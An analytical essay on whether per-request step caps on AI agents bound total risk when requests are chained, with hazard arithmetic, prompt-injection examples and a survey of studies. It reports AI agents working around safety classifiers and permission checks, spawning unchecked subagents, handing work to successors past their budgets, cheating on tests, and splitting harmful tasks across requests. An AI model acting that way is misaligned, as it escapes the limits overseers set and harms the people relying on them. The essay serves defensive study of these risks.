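# Does capping an agent's steps per request bound its risk when requests can be chained?

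## What a step cap counts

A step cap is the maximum number of steps an AI agent may take per request. An AI agent combines a large language model, a program that responds to text with text, with software that turns some of the model's text into actions such as opening a file or sending a payment. Developers set step caps to keep an agent from running indefinitely, and a few designs allow only one action at a time. But people often send many requests, and a task too long for one request may fit into ten. Whether the cap still bounds the risk depends first on what it counts, which varies across agent software.

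### The agent loop

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model inside a loop. The agent plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The software that keeps the loop going is called the harness. They distinguish an agent from a plain prompt to a model by this loop, because it allows several attempts and a change of course when one fails.

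An office assistant might read a firm's email and pay its invoices. A clerk types "Pay this week's invoices", and the harness sends that sentence to the model with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model's first output is a call to the tool that lists unread email. The harness runs the tool and calls the model again with the list. The second output is a request to open three emails that look like invoices. The harness opens them and passes their text back to the model. The third output contains three payment orders, which the bank accepts. The fourth is a message telling the clerk that three invoices are paid, and the loop ends because it contains no tool call.

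The model kept nothing between those four calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, so the caller sends the full conversation history every time. The caller can also write the earlier assistant messages itself, so they need not have come from Claude. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness adds each tool result to the end of the prompt, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Because each call resends the whole history, the total text sent grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. OpenAI accepts this mainly to keep every call stateless, which also suits customers who do not want the company to retain their data.

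Some services store the history for the caller. Anthropic has a test version of this feature, in which a stored conversation expires five minutes after its last use. With these services, the history is on the provider's servers, still outside the model.

An agent is therefore already a chain of single calls. GitHub's *Agent loop*, which covers the company's Copilot agent, describes a loop in which each pass makes exactly one model call, with the full history supplied. The assistant's fourth call differs from its first only in the text the harness put into it. The harness determines which calls belong together, and if anything counts them, it is software of this kind, not the model.

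### Step, request, run, session, principal

The steps a cap counts are usually called "turns", but suppliers use that word in two incompatible ways, so it is safer to have a separate word for each. For GitHub, a turn is one model call and its consequences. For Bolin, it is everything from the user's message to the agent's answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. *Running agents*, a guide to OpenAI's software kit for building agents, uses both senses on one page. It describes a complete run as a single logical turn of a chat, but the *max_turns* setting limits the passes of the loop inside that run.

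A *step* is one pass of the loop, in which the harness calls the model once and runs any tool calls in the output. The assistant took four steps and used no tools in the last one.

A *request* is one instruction from outside the loop that starts the agent working. It doesn't have to be typed by a person. For example, OpenAI offers scheduled automations that start work at a set time, either in a new session or as the continuation of an existing conversation. Text that arrives in the middle of a run as a tool result, such as the words "please settle the attached as well" in an email the assistant opens, is not a request in this sense, even if it affects the model's next output.

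A *run* is everything the agent does in response to one request, until it finishes or something stops it. A *session* is a series of requests that share one conversation history. When the clerk follows up with "now last week's", the harness sends the earlier exchange along with the new message, so the model can work out that the clerk means invoices.

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the requests are made, in this case the firm. Reid and colleagues use the word similarly when they define authorisation as ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal. The firm still counts as one principal if the clerk switches to a second account or opens five sessions in a morning. A supplier who emails the firm is not a principal of the assistant, even though the assistant reads the email.

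### Why developers set caps

LangChain, whose open-source library is a common starting point for building agents, recommends a cap in an older guide, *Cap the max number of iterations*, so that agents "do not go haywire and take too many steps". In the guide's demonstration, a calculator agent receives a prompt designed to make it call a nonexistent tool three times. Without a low cap, the agent continues and finally reports that it made all three calls. With a cap of two iterations, it stops with a notice that it reached the maximum. LangChain's current documentation lists cost control, testing and rate limits among the uses of a cap, and names infinite loops and recursive behaviour under the heading of safety.

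Evaluators worry about much the same problem. *Setting Limits* is a guide to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. It recommends limits because a model may get "stuck" on a task that it has no realistic prospect of completing. All these people want to prevent a single run that does not end.

Short runs were also common among working systems in 2025. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed practitioners and found that, of 60 deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a human had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. The teams they interviewed said they limited steps because of the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the model's planning and the time users would wait. The teams also said they put quality and correctness ahead of security, and usually got security indirectly, through constraints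 such as read-only access.

The survey question behind the 68% was about steps before human intervention, so the figure is not the share of agents with a hard cap. An agent that waits for someone to approve a payment may then continue the same run. A low cap is also not the default everywhere. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the company's software kit for agents sets no limit on steps unless the developer chooses one.

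### How the counters differ

A cap needs a counter, and the cap's effect depends on what increases the count and what resets it to zero.

Most of these counters go up with each model call. TanStack's *maxIterations*, a function in a JavaScript toolkit, stops an agent after a set number of model calls, but TanStack warns that one iteration "can still emit many parallel tool calls". The assistant's third step, for example, included one model call and three payments. To limit payments, a developer needs a separate budget for tool calls, and TanStack suggests running a check before each one. Anthropic's kit runs tools that change something one after another to avoid conflicts, but they still share a single step.

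A single tool call can contain a lot of work. Anthropic's kit includes a tool that starts a subagent, a second agent with its own fresh conversation, and returns only the subagent's final answer to the first agent. The count also depends on what is being counted. Inspect offers separate limits on turns, messages, time, cost and tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). The assistant's run came to four turns by Inspect's definitions but twelve messages: one from the clerk, four from the model and seven tool results.

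It also matters when the cap is checked. Strands Agents, another agent toolkit, checks it at the start of each pass through the loop, so tools from the previous step always run to completion, according to its reference page *strands.types.agent*. With a cap of two, the assistant would have opened the mails and paid nothing, while a cap of three would have let it pay all three invoices but stopped it before it told the clerk.

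Strands Agents applies each cap to one invocation, or run, and its counters "are not cumulative across reuses of the same agent". After a cap stops a run, the agent can start again from the existing message history. In Anthropic's kit, if a new message is waiting when the agent reaches its limit, the count starts over for that message. A developer can also resume the capped session with its context restored, and Anthropic's sample program prints a suggestion to do so. In OpenAI's kit, the developer passes the limit to each run separately.

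A break in the work does not always reset the count. The version of *Running agents* on OpenAI's developer site tells developers to treat a wait for human approval as a pause within the same run, partly to keep turn counts consistent. A new run resets the counter, and the software determines when one begins.

Going past a cap can be the recommended procedure. When Claude uses tools on Anthropic's own servers, such as web search, the loop stops by default after ten iterations per request. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* tells developers to send the unfinished response back unchanged, with no new message from the user, so that Claude can continue where it left off. Because the cap of ten only pauses the work, the sample code also stops after five requests, which allows up to fifty iterations for a single question from a user.

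Some counters cover more than a single run. LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* has one limit per run and another per thread, or session, and the thread count persists across runs. The example in the documentation allows five model calls per run and ten per thread. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a similar control in a gateway, a program that sits between applications and models. The gateway counts model calls per session, and the example stops at 25 calls or five dollars. The caller supplies the identifier that links each call to a session, and the counters expire after an hour by default.

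Suppose the clerk makes a second request in the same session, ten minutes after the first, for the previous week's invoices. The assistant again takes four steps and makes three payments. If every limit is high enough for both runs to finish, the counters read as follows.

| Counter | What raises it | After the first run | After the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Agents, turns | Model calls, each with its tools | 4 | 4 |
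| Anthropic, maximum turns | Steps that use tools | 3 | 3 |
| LangChain, run limit | Model calls in the run | 4 | 4 |
| LangChain, thread limit | Model calls in the thread | 4 | 8 |
| LiteLLM, maximum iterations | Model calls under one session identifier | 4 | 8, if the caller sends the same identifier |
| The firm's bank statement | Payments | 3 | 6 |

None of the software counters in the table keeps a running total for each principal. If the clerk had opened a new session with a new identifier for the second request, all of them would have started from zero.

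### One action per request

The tightest cap is a *single-action design*, in which the agent may take one action per request and then must stop. The cap has to count tool calls rather than steps, since a single step of the assistant's run contained three payments.

The clerk would find this assistant rather tedious. "Pay this week's invoices" would produce only a list of unread mail. The clerk would then have to ask for each email and later for each payment, so the seven tool calls of the original run would need seven requests. In return, someone could review the results of each action before the next one, provided that a person is sending the requests and reads them.

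A developer who sets a step cap to save money needs it only to stop the occasional endless run. One who relies on it for safety needs it to limit the total harm the agent can do. An assistant that can make only one payment per run cannot empty the firm's account in that run, and it is easy to generalize from that run to the assistant's behavior as a whole. The claim to test is that limiting every run to *n* steps also limits the total harm.

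## What a cap on a single run does limit

The safety case for a step cap is that it limits exposure, since every step is another opportunity for an agent to do something it shouldn't. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) expresses this as a formula, which a developer can use to calculate the largest cap that keeps the risk of a run below a chosen level.

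### How a run can end

At each step in Bouke's model, a run either continues or ends in one of three ways. In an *approved completion*, the agent finishes the task within the limits its operator has set. In a *safe stop*, it reports that it can't do the task, or hands it to a person, and then does nothing more. In an *out-of-scope effect*, one of its actions changes something outside those limits, for example by paying a supplier whom nobody has approved. If the bank rejects such a payment, there is no effect and the run continues. A run that reaches the cap before any of these endings is unfinished.

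Each ending has a *hazard*, the probability that it happens at the next step if the run is still going. Let e be the hazard of an out-of-scope effect, s that of completion and g that of a safe stop, and let h be their sum. The hazards compete because a run can end in only one way. In the simplest version of the model, each hazard is the same at every step.

For the out-of-scope effect to come at step t, the run must first get through t − 1 steps without ending, which has probability (1 − h)^(t − 1). It must then go out of scope, which has probability e. Summing over the first K steps gives the probability of an out-of-scope effect under a cap of K:

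F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Without a cap, the bracket approaches 1 and the probability approaches e/h, the out-of-scope share of all endings. The case for caps is strongest when the task is impossible within the agent's limits (s = 0) and the agent never stops safely (g = 0). Then e/h equals 1, and an uncapped run is certain to go out of scope eventually, however small e is. If e is 0.001, a cap of 11 steps lowers that probability from 100% to 1.1%.

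To find the largest cap for a given tolerance ε, set F(K) to be no greater than ε and solve for K:

K_max = ln(1 − εh / e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

If the tolerance is at least e/h, no cap is necessary, because even an endless run stays within it.

### Eleven steps

Suppose the office assistant has a hazard per step of 0.001 for an out-of-scope effect and 0.02 for completion, and never stops safely. The total hazard is 0.021, so without a cap 0.001/0.021, or 4.8%, of its runs end in an out-of-scope effect. If the firm will tolerate 1%, the formula gives ln(0.79)/ln(0.979), or 11.1, so the cap is 11 steps. The probability is 0.99% at 11 steps and 1.07% at 12.

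The 11-step cap removes almost four fifths of a run's risk, but it removes the same share of the useful work. Only about 20% of runs are complete by step 11, and 79% reach the cap unfinished. With constant hazards, a cap cuts good and bad endings by the same factor, so the assistant produces one out-of-scope effect for every twenty completed tasks with a cap of 11 steps, a cap of 50 or no cap.

Changing the hazards has a different effect from changing the cap:

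| Assistant | Out of scope without a cap | Largest cap for a 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.8% | 11 steps |
| Out-of-scope hazard halved, to 0.0005 | 2.4% | 25 steps |
| Safe-stop hazard raised from 0 to 0.02 | 2.4% | 12 steps |
| Completion hazard raised to 0.1 | 0.99% | No cap needed |

An assistant that works five times as fast needs no cap, since it usually finishes before anything goes wrong. Halving the out-of-scope hazard more than doubles the number of steps the firm can allow. Bouke treats that hazard as the probability that the agent attempts something out of scope multiplied by the probability that the attempt succeeds. Training and instructions mainly affect the first factor, while permissions and isolation from other systems mainly affect the second. A cap only limits the number of steps that carry this hazard, without changing either factor.

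The ratio of bad endings to good ones is not enough to set a cap. In Bouke's example, two agents have ten steps each, and at every step each agent is as likely to complete its task as to cause an out-of-scope effect. For the first agent, the probability of each ending is 0.01 per step, which gives a run about a 9% chance of an out-of-scope effect. For the second, it is 0.10 per step and the chance is about 45%, because more runs reach one of the two endings before the cap.

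### Conditions on the number

Bouke describes the result as a bound that depends on the model, "not a guarantee". The formula for the largest cap assumes constant hazards. If they vary, a developer has to add up the risk step by step and set the cap at the last step where the total is within the tolerance.

A cruder bound needs only a ceiling on the out-of-scope hazard. If that hazard never exceeds 0.001 at any step, the risk over K steps cannot exceed K × 0.001, whatever the other hazards are. Ten steps are therefore within a 1% tolerance, only one fewer than the formula allows. The firm still needs to know the ceiling, which has to hold for the tasks the assistant actually gets.

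It is unsettled whether hazards stay level during a run, and the best evidence concerns ordinary task failure, not out-of-scope effects. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) re-examined data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Earlier analysts had plotted success against task length and concluded that the hazard of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao showed that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard within each task is constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and for the five frontier models in one METR data set they pointed to a rising hazard. In a second data set, the result depended on the source of the human completion times. Zhao adds that the pattern could arise if human time is only a loose measure of a task's difficulty.

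*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found a rise in errors per step more directly, but in older and smaller models. The models' accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. If out-of-scope hazards rise in the same way, a cap reduces risk by more than the formula predicts, because it cuts off the riskiest part of the run. A developer who measured the hazard in short runs and then raised the cap would also underestimate the added risk.

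The cap may also change the hazards, because an agent that knows how many steps it has left could hurry, take a shortcut or give up early. Bouke's estimate would then hold only for the budget under which it was measured.

Agents that aren't told their budget may hardly react to it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a standard agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches with a budget of 30 tool calls and 14.2 with a budget of 100. Agents that could see their budget adapted their strategy to it, but they may not judge it well. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well five frontier agents could estimate the budget they still needed, and found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between this skill and general ability.

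Pressure can also make an agent less careful. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave models a task that either of two tools could complete. The safe tool kept returning errors, and the instructions warned against the harmful one. It then added pressures such as time limits and scarce resources. Models chose the harmful tool more often as the pressure grew, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a score of 79%. The dangers were simulated, the models date from 2025, and a deadline is not quite the same as a step cap. Still, the result is a reason to measure the hazard again after telling an agent about its cap.

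Letting the agent flag a task for a human may work better than a countdown. Bouke cites an experiment with programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, in which GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time without this option and 9% with it. The published totals don't show whether the option mainly increased safe stops or changed the agent's behaviour more generally. Either way, the effect came from an option the agent could choose, whereas a cap interrupts the agent at a point unrelated to the task's difficulty.

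The hazards of 0.001 and 0.02 are made up to illustrate the arithmetic, and real values are hard to find. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agent safety and found none that released everything needed to estimate all the hazards. Ninety did not report whether the agent knew its budget. The evaluations also used 17 different units, from tool calls to minutes, so a hazard from one may be of little use under another's cap.

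### Cost and review

A step cap limits a run's cost more reliably than its risk. A cap of K steps allows at most K model calls in the main loop and limits how much history the run can build up and resend.

Endless loops occur in published software. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat costly operations without an effective limit. Their tool reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects. One loop kept calling the language model as long as the model's output contained a request for a web search, and each pass made the history longer. The code had a break statement, but it only ended an inner loop. The scan could find only loops that are visible in the code, so more than 47 projects may be affected.

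They also found that a cap has to be on the path that repeats. Developers sometimes leave it out, misconfigure it or attach it to something else. Asking the model to restrain itself is no substitute. *MuninAI* (2026) tested two prompt changes meant to control a research assistant's tool use, and neither helped. A hard limit of 30 tool calls then lowered the longest run from 43 calls to 31, with no measurable loss in how well the answers matched their sources.

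A cap also returns the work to a person at regular intervals. How much that helps depends on where the pause falls. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, built a system for business software. Before it does sensitive or multi-step work, it shows the user the planned actions, and the user can approve them, remove some or cancel everything. In 25 trials the system completed 23 tasks with no unsafe action. With the permission filter, the input checks and the confirmation switched off, it completed 17, and two changes to the wrong customer record got through. The user had permission to make those changes and the data were in the correct form, so only asking the user could have caught them.

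In this result, the pause came before the consequential action and did not depend on a step count. A cap interrupts the agent after a fixed number of steps, whatever it is doing, which could be just after the office assistant has paid the invoices.

### Drift in long conversations

Developers have also limited the length of conversations, because models can behave worse as a conversation grows. In February 2023, Microsoft had just opened a chat version of its Bing search engine to early users. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes conversations in which Bing told one user that their marriage was unhappy and insisted to another that the year was still 2022. Microsoft attributed the odd behaviour to long sessions of 15 or more questions.

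Microsoft then limited Bing Chat users to five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and its answer, so this capped requests, not steps in a run. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that the system had to clear the context after each session "so the model won't get confused", and said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* records that the session limit soon rose to six turns and then to eight.

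Much newer models still have related problems. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep following a safety rule that a user gives early in a conversation, such as asking before deleting email. After some harmless conversation on other topics, the user tells the agent to resume the task. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of cases when the intervening conversation was short, and in 12.4% when it lasted 56 to 160 turns. If the user restated the rule on resuming the task, the rate fell back to 1.0%, even with the long history. The agent could still follow the rule after a long conversation, but it was more likely to break it if the user had stated it only near the start.

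Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that prohibitions fade faster than requirements. In conversations padded with descriptions of extra tools, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included a required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B broke almost none of the rules. These were formatting rules, which may not fade at the same rate as a ban on revealing passwords. Gamage recommends limiting the length of sessions or repeating the rules. However, the amount of text predicted failures, while the number of turns had no measurable effect of its own, so a limit on turns is only an indirect way of limiting the text.

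The problem also varies with the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that a model's internal state stayed close to its usual assistant character during coding and writing, but moved far from it in conversations about therapy or philosophy. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports that in real sessions with older adults on physical wellness, the share of the assistant's turns that strayed from its role rose from 3% at the start to a later peak of 38%. In social sessions, it never exceeded 11%.

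Clearing the history helps with some of this. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models lost accuracy on maths problems that arrived piece by piece, and that removing their earlier answers, which had often confused them, restored part of it. Shortening the history is less reliable. In the long coding sessions in *ContextEcho* (2026), compacting the context did not reliably restore a model's usual manner, but a single reminder largely did. Mittal's agents made more errors with a shortened history because their tasks depended on results from earlier steps.

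A step cap alone provides little of this benefit. It limits how much text one run can add, but the next request in the same session still includes the earlier conversation. To get the effect Microsoft wanted, the developer must also start a new session, which loses the clerk's safety rules along with everything else unless the harness restates them.

### The action-selector pattern

Single-action designs seem to go further and protect against *prompt injection*, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. For example, a supplier's email might include an instruction to send the money to a different account. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple design that is immune to this, the *action-selector pattern*. The language model translates the user's request into calls from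 a fixed list written by the developer. The software carries out the calls and returns none of the results to the model.

A customer service chatbot of this kind could fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the page for changing a password. Hostile text in the order records can't influence its choice, because the model never reads them. But the restriction also makes the chatbot less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider an assistant that sorts the files on a computer. With a fixed list of commands, it is safe from injected instructions, but the people who write the commands must do most of the work, and the model can no longer read a file to tell whether it concerns taxes.

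This benefit doesn't depend on taking one action at a time, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues let the model select "one or more" calls. An assistant that chose three standing payments at once, without reading any email, would be as well protected as one that chose a single payment. The researchers also describe a looser design, *plan-then-execute*, in which the model fixes its list of actions before it sees any outside data. Text in a calendar entry can then corrupt the content of an email the agent sends, but it can't add another action to the list.

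The single-action assistant from the clerk's office lists the unread mail on the first request and opens the supplier's email on the second. On the third request, "pay that invoice", the harness sends the model the conversation so far, including the text of the email. The model now chooses its action after reading hostile text, so the one payment it is allowed to make can go to the wrong account.

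If a run stops after one action, the model can't see that action's result during the run. This protection ends when a later request includes the result. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base all their designs on a principle that specifies no number of steps: once an agent has taken in untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

A person who reviews each action might notice the wrong account number, but a single-action design requires that attention at every step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions.

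### What one step can do

A cap on steps does not limit the size of the damage, even if nobody sends a second request. The formula gives the probability of an out-of-scope effect, not its severity. An assistant limited to one payment per run can empty the firm's account with that payment unless something else limits its size.

Suppose the account holds $500,000 and the assistant may take only one step, with the same hazard of 0.001. If the out-of-scope effect is a transfer of the entire balance, the expected loss is $500 per run. An assistant with no step cap but a $100 limit on each payment goes out of scope in 4.8% of runs, and its expected loss is less than $5 per run. For a severe and irreversible action, limiting the size reduces expected loss far more than limiting the steps.

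Mistakes of this kind can happen without an attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant with full access to a computer's command line might delete many files by accident. Bouke's audit includes a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a production database (the live data of a working service), and a deletion command can do that much damage in one step.

A single step can also contain many actions, as with the assistant's three payments. In the *code-then-execute* pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe, the model writes a program that calls the tools. A short loop in such a program could pay a thousand invoices after a single model call. The amount of work per step also differs between agents with the same cap. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) compared two research agents under limits of 30 to 50 "decisions". One agent could only issue queries,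 though it could issue several at a time. The other could also control how it processed the search results, and it solved 12 to 13 percentage points more of the tasks.

If each payment has a 0.001 chance of going out of scope and a step contains ten payments, the hazard of the step is almost 0.01. With a completion hazard of 0.02, the risk per run under the 11-step cap is then about 9.5% instead of 1%. To stay within its tolerance, the firm would have to lower the cap to a single step or cap payments instead of steps.

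## Why limits on each request do not add up to a limit on the total

An 11-step cap holds the risk of one run of the office assistant to 1%, but the firm wants to limit its losses over a month or a year. A cap of *n* steps per run allows *n* × *R* steps over *R* requests, so it limits the total only if something also limits *R*.

*Chaining* means using several requests, each within its cap, to carry out one task. The argument that chaining defeats a step cap has four premises:

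1. The harm depends on the sum of the agent's effects, not on any one run.
2. Something useful survives from run to run.
3. Someone or something can start the next run.
4. No counter spans the runs.

If all four premises are true, an agent can complete a task of any length under any cap, one piece at a time. Each of the usual defences of caps depends on one of these premises being false, which is the case in some deployments.

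### Deployments where a cap is enough

People who say that a short run can't do much damage are assuming that harm doesn't add up across runs. This is true when the effects of one run wear off before the next. Suppose an agent tests the freezers in a warehouse, each step switches the cooling off for a minute, and the food spoils after an hour without cooling. An 11-step cap limits each interruption to 11 minutes, and a hundred such runs do no harm if the freezers have time to recover in between. A bank balance doesn't recover between runs, so fifty wrong payments of $100 cost $5,000 whether the agent makes them in one run or in fifty.

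Another defence is that the agent starts each run with no *carried state*, which is anything left by one run that a later run can use, such as files, memory, messages or changes in the world. For example, a developer might test an agent on a 40-step break-in inside a sealed computer, restore the computer from the same copy after every run, and record only whether the break-in succeeded. Under an 11-step cap, every run starts from the first step and none can finish. In an office, wiping the agent's memory does not remove all carried state, because a clerk can paste an earlier answer into a new request, and an invoice paid in one run is still paid in the next.

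Runs need to pass state to one another only when the harm takes longer than one run. If thirty unrelated requests each carry a small risk of a wrong payment, those risks add up even if no run passes anything to the next.

A cap is also enough if the agent runs only once. A firm might use an agent to move its customer list to a new system and then withdraw the agent's password. The firm's risk stays at 1%. The agent's supplier faces a higher risk, because with 1,000 independent customers of this kind, at least one out-of-scope effect is almost certain. In regular use, the defence of a cap relies on a person having to make each request and noticing if something is wrong. That defence fails if a schedule or a program sends the requests, or if the person sending them wants the harm.

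Finally, a separate limit on the number of requests may bound the total. If the firm allows the assistant three requests in all, an 11-step cap allows 33 steps, and with a hazard of 0.001 per step the total risk is at most 3.3%. The cap contributes to that bound, but without the limit of three it would not bound the total. The limit also has to count all the requests that serve the same task. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a monitor can stop an attack if it can group all the requests for the attacker's task, and that identities the service cannot link prevent this grouping.

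### The arithmetic of repeated runs

If each run has probability F of an out-of-scope effect and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one such effect in N runs is

1 − (1 − F)^N

Bouke gives this formula for N agents working separately, and it also applies to one agent that receives N separate requests. The results below use the assistant's earlier hazards per step of 0.001 for an out-of-scope effect and 0.02 for completion.

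| Requests | Cap of 1 step | Cap of 11 steps | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 26% | 77% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |
| 250 | 22% | 92% | over 99.9% |

A firm that chose the 11-step cap for a 1% risk per request faces a 26% risk over thirty requests, or six weeks at one request per working day. To keep the total risk over all thirty within 1%, it would have to keep the risk of each run to about 0.03%. No step cap can do this, because a single step already carries a 0.1% risk.

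The table compares equal numbers of requests, not equal amounts of work. Under the 11-step cap, only about six of the thirty tasks are complete when the runs end. If the clerk asks the assistant to continue each unfinished task until it reaches an ending, and the assistant picks up where it stopped, the risk for the thirty tasks is 77%, the same as without a cap. A one-step cap leads to the same risk, but the clerk has to send about 1,400 requests.

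When an out-of-scope effect is the only thing that can end a run before the cap, the total risk depends on the total number of steps, not on the cap. With a hazard of 0.001 per step, the assistant has a 98% chance (0.999^20) of getting through a 20-step run safely, but only a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of getting through fifty such runs. The risk over those 1,000 steps is therefore 63%, and it would be the same for a single 1,000-step run or for 1,000 single-action requests.

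The expected number of out-of-scope effects is higher for the fifty short runs (0.99) than for the long run (0.63), because the long run ends at its first out-of-scope effect, while the short runs continue unless someone stops the whole series. Bouke therefore lists a stop that applies to every agent as one of the conditions for treating many small budgets as one large budget.

Published rates for current models can be much lower than 1%, but they apply to far more work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting subagents with those checks switched off. Each time, the model was trying to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a rate that includes only the cases the monitoring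 caught. At exactly 0.01%, 10,000 independent completions would have a 63% chance of including at least one such case, and a million would include about a hundred.

### When runs are not independent

The 26% figure assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful when they share a model, a set of instructions and a mailbox. Bouke shows that without this assumption, the probability of at least one out-of-scope effect is between F and N × F, which is 1% to 30% for the thirty requests.

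At the lower end, the chance of any wrong payment is 1% because either all thirty runs go wrong together or none does. The expected number of wrong payments is still 0.3, so instead of a 26% chance of at least one wrong payment (usually just one), the firm faces a 1% chance of thirty.

Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assistant misreads the layout of a regular supplier's invoices. If it does, a tenth of its runs go wrong, and otherwise none do. The average risk per run is still 1%, but the risk of at least one wrong payment over thirty runs is 9.6%, and a firm whose assistant misreads the layout can expect about three.

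Tests show that repeated prompt injection attempts can be far from independent. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, operating a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach that rate, and 200 would have made success practically certain. The attack probably failed on some targets however often it was repeated and succeeded quickly on others.

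The same attack failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. If the risk of each attempt is zero, repeating the attack adds no risk. But 200 failures are also consistent with a small risk per attempt, since at a true success rate of 0.1%, 200 independent attempts would all fail 82% of the time.

Runs can also affect each other by sharing what they find. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of discovering a way around payment approval. A run that discovers it uses it at once and writes it down, and each later run then has a 50% chance of using it. Over thirty runs, this sharing leaves the chance of at least one unapproved payment at 26% but raises the expected number from 0.3 to about 2.2.

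OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents in separate test runs that shared discoveries, continued each other's work and pooled computing power, achieving far more than any one of them might have alone. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one agent whose computing budget was running out handed its work to a successor with more resources, so the work continued beyond the first agent's budget.

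Bouke treats N runs that share findings as one run with N times the budget, but only as a null hypothesis for experiments to test, because sharing may change the hazards themselves. For example, a note about the way around approval makes later runs more dangerous, while a note that a supplier's account number looks false would make them safer.

### Accidental and directed harm

The harm discussed so far is accidental. Nobody wants the wrong payment, and it happens by chance at some average rate. In *directed harm*, someone who wants the result chooses the requests, their order and which ones to retry after a failure.

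An average success rate can understate what a user who knows a system's weaknesses can achieve. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to phrase a forbidden request. In one system, each phrasing works 0.1% of the time. In another, one phrasing always works and the other 999 never do. A user who picks a phrasing at random for each request has the same chance of succeeding at least once in either system, 0.1% with one request and 63% with 1,000. A user who knows which phrasing works in the second system succeeds there immediately, but still has only a 0.1% chance per request in the first.

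In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how the risk of unwanted behaviour varies between queries. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that a model's answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. They found that many queries that seem harmless in a single test have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, and that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest values. Their forecasting method extrapolates from the ten highest values in a small test. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions.

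For directed harm, *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries, is more relevant than an average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that at least one of n future queries exceeds a chosen level of risk. If 1% of queries exceed that level, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 queries will.

Both methods assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. That assumption fits accidents better than it fits a person who learns from each refusal. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, likewise argues that 6,000 failed attacks don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would fail. If those attempts were independent, the failures would suggest a success rate below about 0.05% for attacks of the same kind, but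 they are not evidence about other kinds.

Retries also help someone who chains requests more than a cap hurts them. Suppose a task has six pieces and each request succeeds 95% of the time. The chance that all six succeed is 74%. If they can retry each piece once, that chance rises to 98.5%.

A harmful task can succeed across several runs even when the probability of completing it in any single run is zero. No 11-step run can complete a 40-step fraud, but four runs can if each continues from the last. N × F is a valid upper limit for accidents that happen within a single run, however the runs are correlated. It does not apply to harm that takes several runs to produce, and for this fraud it would give a limit of zero.

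### How privacy losses add up

Research on databases offers a stricter way of counting across requests. Suppose a firm answers questions about total salaries but not individual ones. Someone asks for the total for all twenty employees and then for the total without the manager. Each answer looks harmless, but subtracting the second from the first gives the manager's salary.

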